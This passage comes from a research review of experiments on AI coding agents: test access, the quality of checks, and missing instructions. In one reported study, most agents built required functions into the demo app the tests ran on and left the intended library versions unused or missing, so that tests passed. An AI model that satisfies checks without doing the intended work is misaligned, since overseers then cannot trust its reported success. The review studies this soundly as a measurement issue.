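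This was a fairly weak intervention. Agents started or stopped writing test files as asked on only 37% to 93% of the issues, and they could still run the project's existing tests. Some of the new runs used a different version of the scaffold or a different provider, and each model had only one attempt per issue in each condition. GPT-5.2 solved 359 issues each time, but 27 of them were different, which shows how much individual results can vary between runs.

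In *To Run or Not to Run*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) made a stronger change. They took away agents' ability to run a project's code by telling them not to run tests and not installing the software the project needs. Three agents attempted the same 200 issues with and without these restrictions. For the two commercial agents, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Codex with GPT-5.2, unrestricted access raised the solve rate by an average of only 1.25 percentage points. If the outcome differed between conditions on 15% of issues, the 95% interval would run from about −2.5 to +5 percentage points. An open-source agent with the older Qwen2.5-Coder-32B solved 10% of issues in both conditions.

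The checks seem to have helped so little because they rarely caught the mistakes that mattered. Between 81% and 100% of the commercial agents' failed attempts had passed the tests that the agent chose to run. An agent that misunderstands an issue will probably test for the wrong behaviour. The Qwen agent had a different problem. Only 11% of its failures passed its own checks, so it could often detect that its fix was wrong but couldn't correct it.

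Better tests make a bigger difference. *Can Old Tests Do New Tricks for Resolving SWE Issues?* (2025) reports that the Agentless pipeline solved 2.4% to 4.1% more issues when it used a small set of relevant existing tests instead of its default set. The improvement was 9.4% to 12.9% when it also used tests that reproduce the reported bug.

*TDFlow* (Han, Maddikayala and colleagues, 2025) went furthest by giving its system the benchmark's own tests, which agents normally can't see. The system solved 94.3% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 68.0% when it had to write its own tests. If METR's average slope held for this benchmark, that improvement would be equivalent to making the tasks about 11 times shorter. This is roughly in line with Greenblatt's estimate that time horizons are 20 times longer on easily verified software tasks.

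But these tests both let the system check its work and showed exactly what the graders wanted, including details that an issue might leave open. The system solved 93.3% of the issues where all its own tests were valid, meaning they failed on the original code and passed with the correct fix. That suggests a good check is enough, even if it doesn't come from the graders. However, issues that are easy to write a valid test for may also be easy to fix.

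An experiment at Microsoft separated checking from specification more cleanly. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked two agents to rebuild an interactive data table as a reusable library in a different programming framework. The agents always had the original, working program as their specification. In some runs they could also use 222 tests, seeing each test's name and whether it passed, but not its code.

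In the six runs without the tests, the results passed 148 to 189 of them, compared with 221 or 222 in the 11 runs where agents used the tests. The test names still gave the agents hints about which behaviours mattered, but the specification was otherwise the same. The benefit is much larger than in the bug-fixing experiments, perhaps because this project has hundreds of small requirements that are easy to miss. But this is only one project, with 18 runs in total.

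Part of the extra success also came from how the tests measured it. The tests ran on a demonstration app, and in seven of the 11 runs the agent had built at least one of four main functions into the app, leaving the library's version unused or missing. If success means passing all 222 tests with the library performing all four functions, only four of the 11 runs succeeded, and none of the runs without the tests did.

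These results suggest that ratings of checkability should distinguish a reliable check that comes with the task from one the agent must build. The 2026 analysis of METR's tasks counted both as a usable proxy for the score, which may have diluted a real effect. The experiments can't measure how checkability affects success through training, because the models had already been trained. To measure that, a developer would have to train two copies of a model, one with some kind of checkable task and one without, and compare them on that kind of work.

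### Leaving out part of the instructions

Missing information has some of the largest effects in these experiments. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes seven versions of each of 48 tasks. One is complete, and each of the others leaves the goal, the context (such as which data to use) or the constraints (such as which files are off limits) either ambiguous or missing. Five models attempted every version three times in each of four scaffolds, for 20,160 runs. Success required finishing the intended work and obeying all the original constraints.

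| Version | Finished the work | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 76.5% |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 25.0% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 12.5% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 27.8% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 19.4% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 33.7% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 0.0% |

The last row is partly a result of the grading, because agents finished the work as often as before but broke rules that nobody had told them about. Nobody could reliably produce a result that the instructions don't describe, so the low scores for missing goals don't show that agents reason badly. Agents could ask for clarification, but they never got an answer. If every agent that asked had done as well as it did on the complete version, success with missing goals would have been 36.6% instead of 12.5%.

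The effects also differed between models. The two GPT models had the highest success rates on the complete tasks but ranked fourth and fifth out of five on the incomplete ones. DeepSeek V4 Pro had the lowest success rate on the complete tasks but the highest when the goal was missing. A single coefficient for clarity would not show these differences.

The type of missing detail also matters. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) varied the instructions for 69 families of server-management tasks while keeping the environment and the correct action the same. Agents acted on the wrong system mainly when the instructions were vague about which system to change. Cues about how much damage an action could do had little influence.

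Agents can recover much of the lost performance by asking questions, but they rarely do so unless told to. When Vijayvargiya and colleagues required agents to question the simulated user, solve rates on shortened issues rose by up to 74%, and Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its performance on the full issues.

These effects are hard to see in the regressions. Removing the goal in AM-Bench lowered success by 64 points, but prompt features added almost nothing to Al-Haque and Johnson's predictions. A measure of grammar can't detect a missing goal. And if nearly all the issues in Al-Haque and Johnson's data described what needed fixing, even a perfect rating of clarity would have added little to the predictions.
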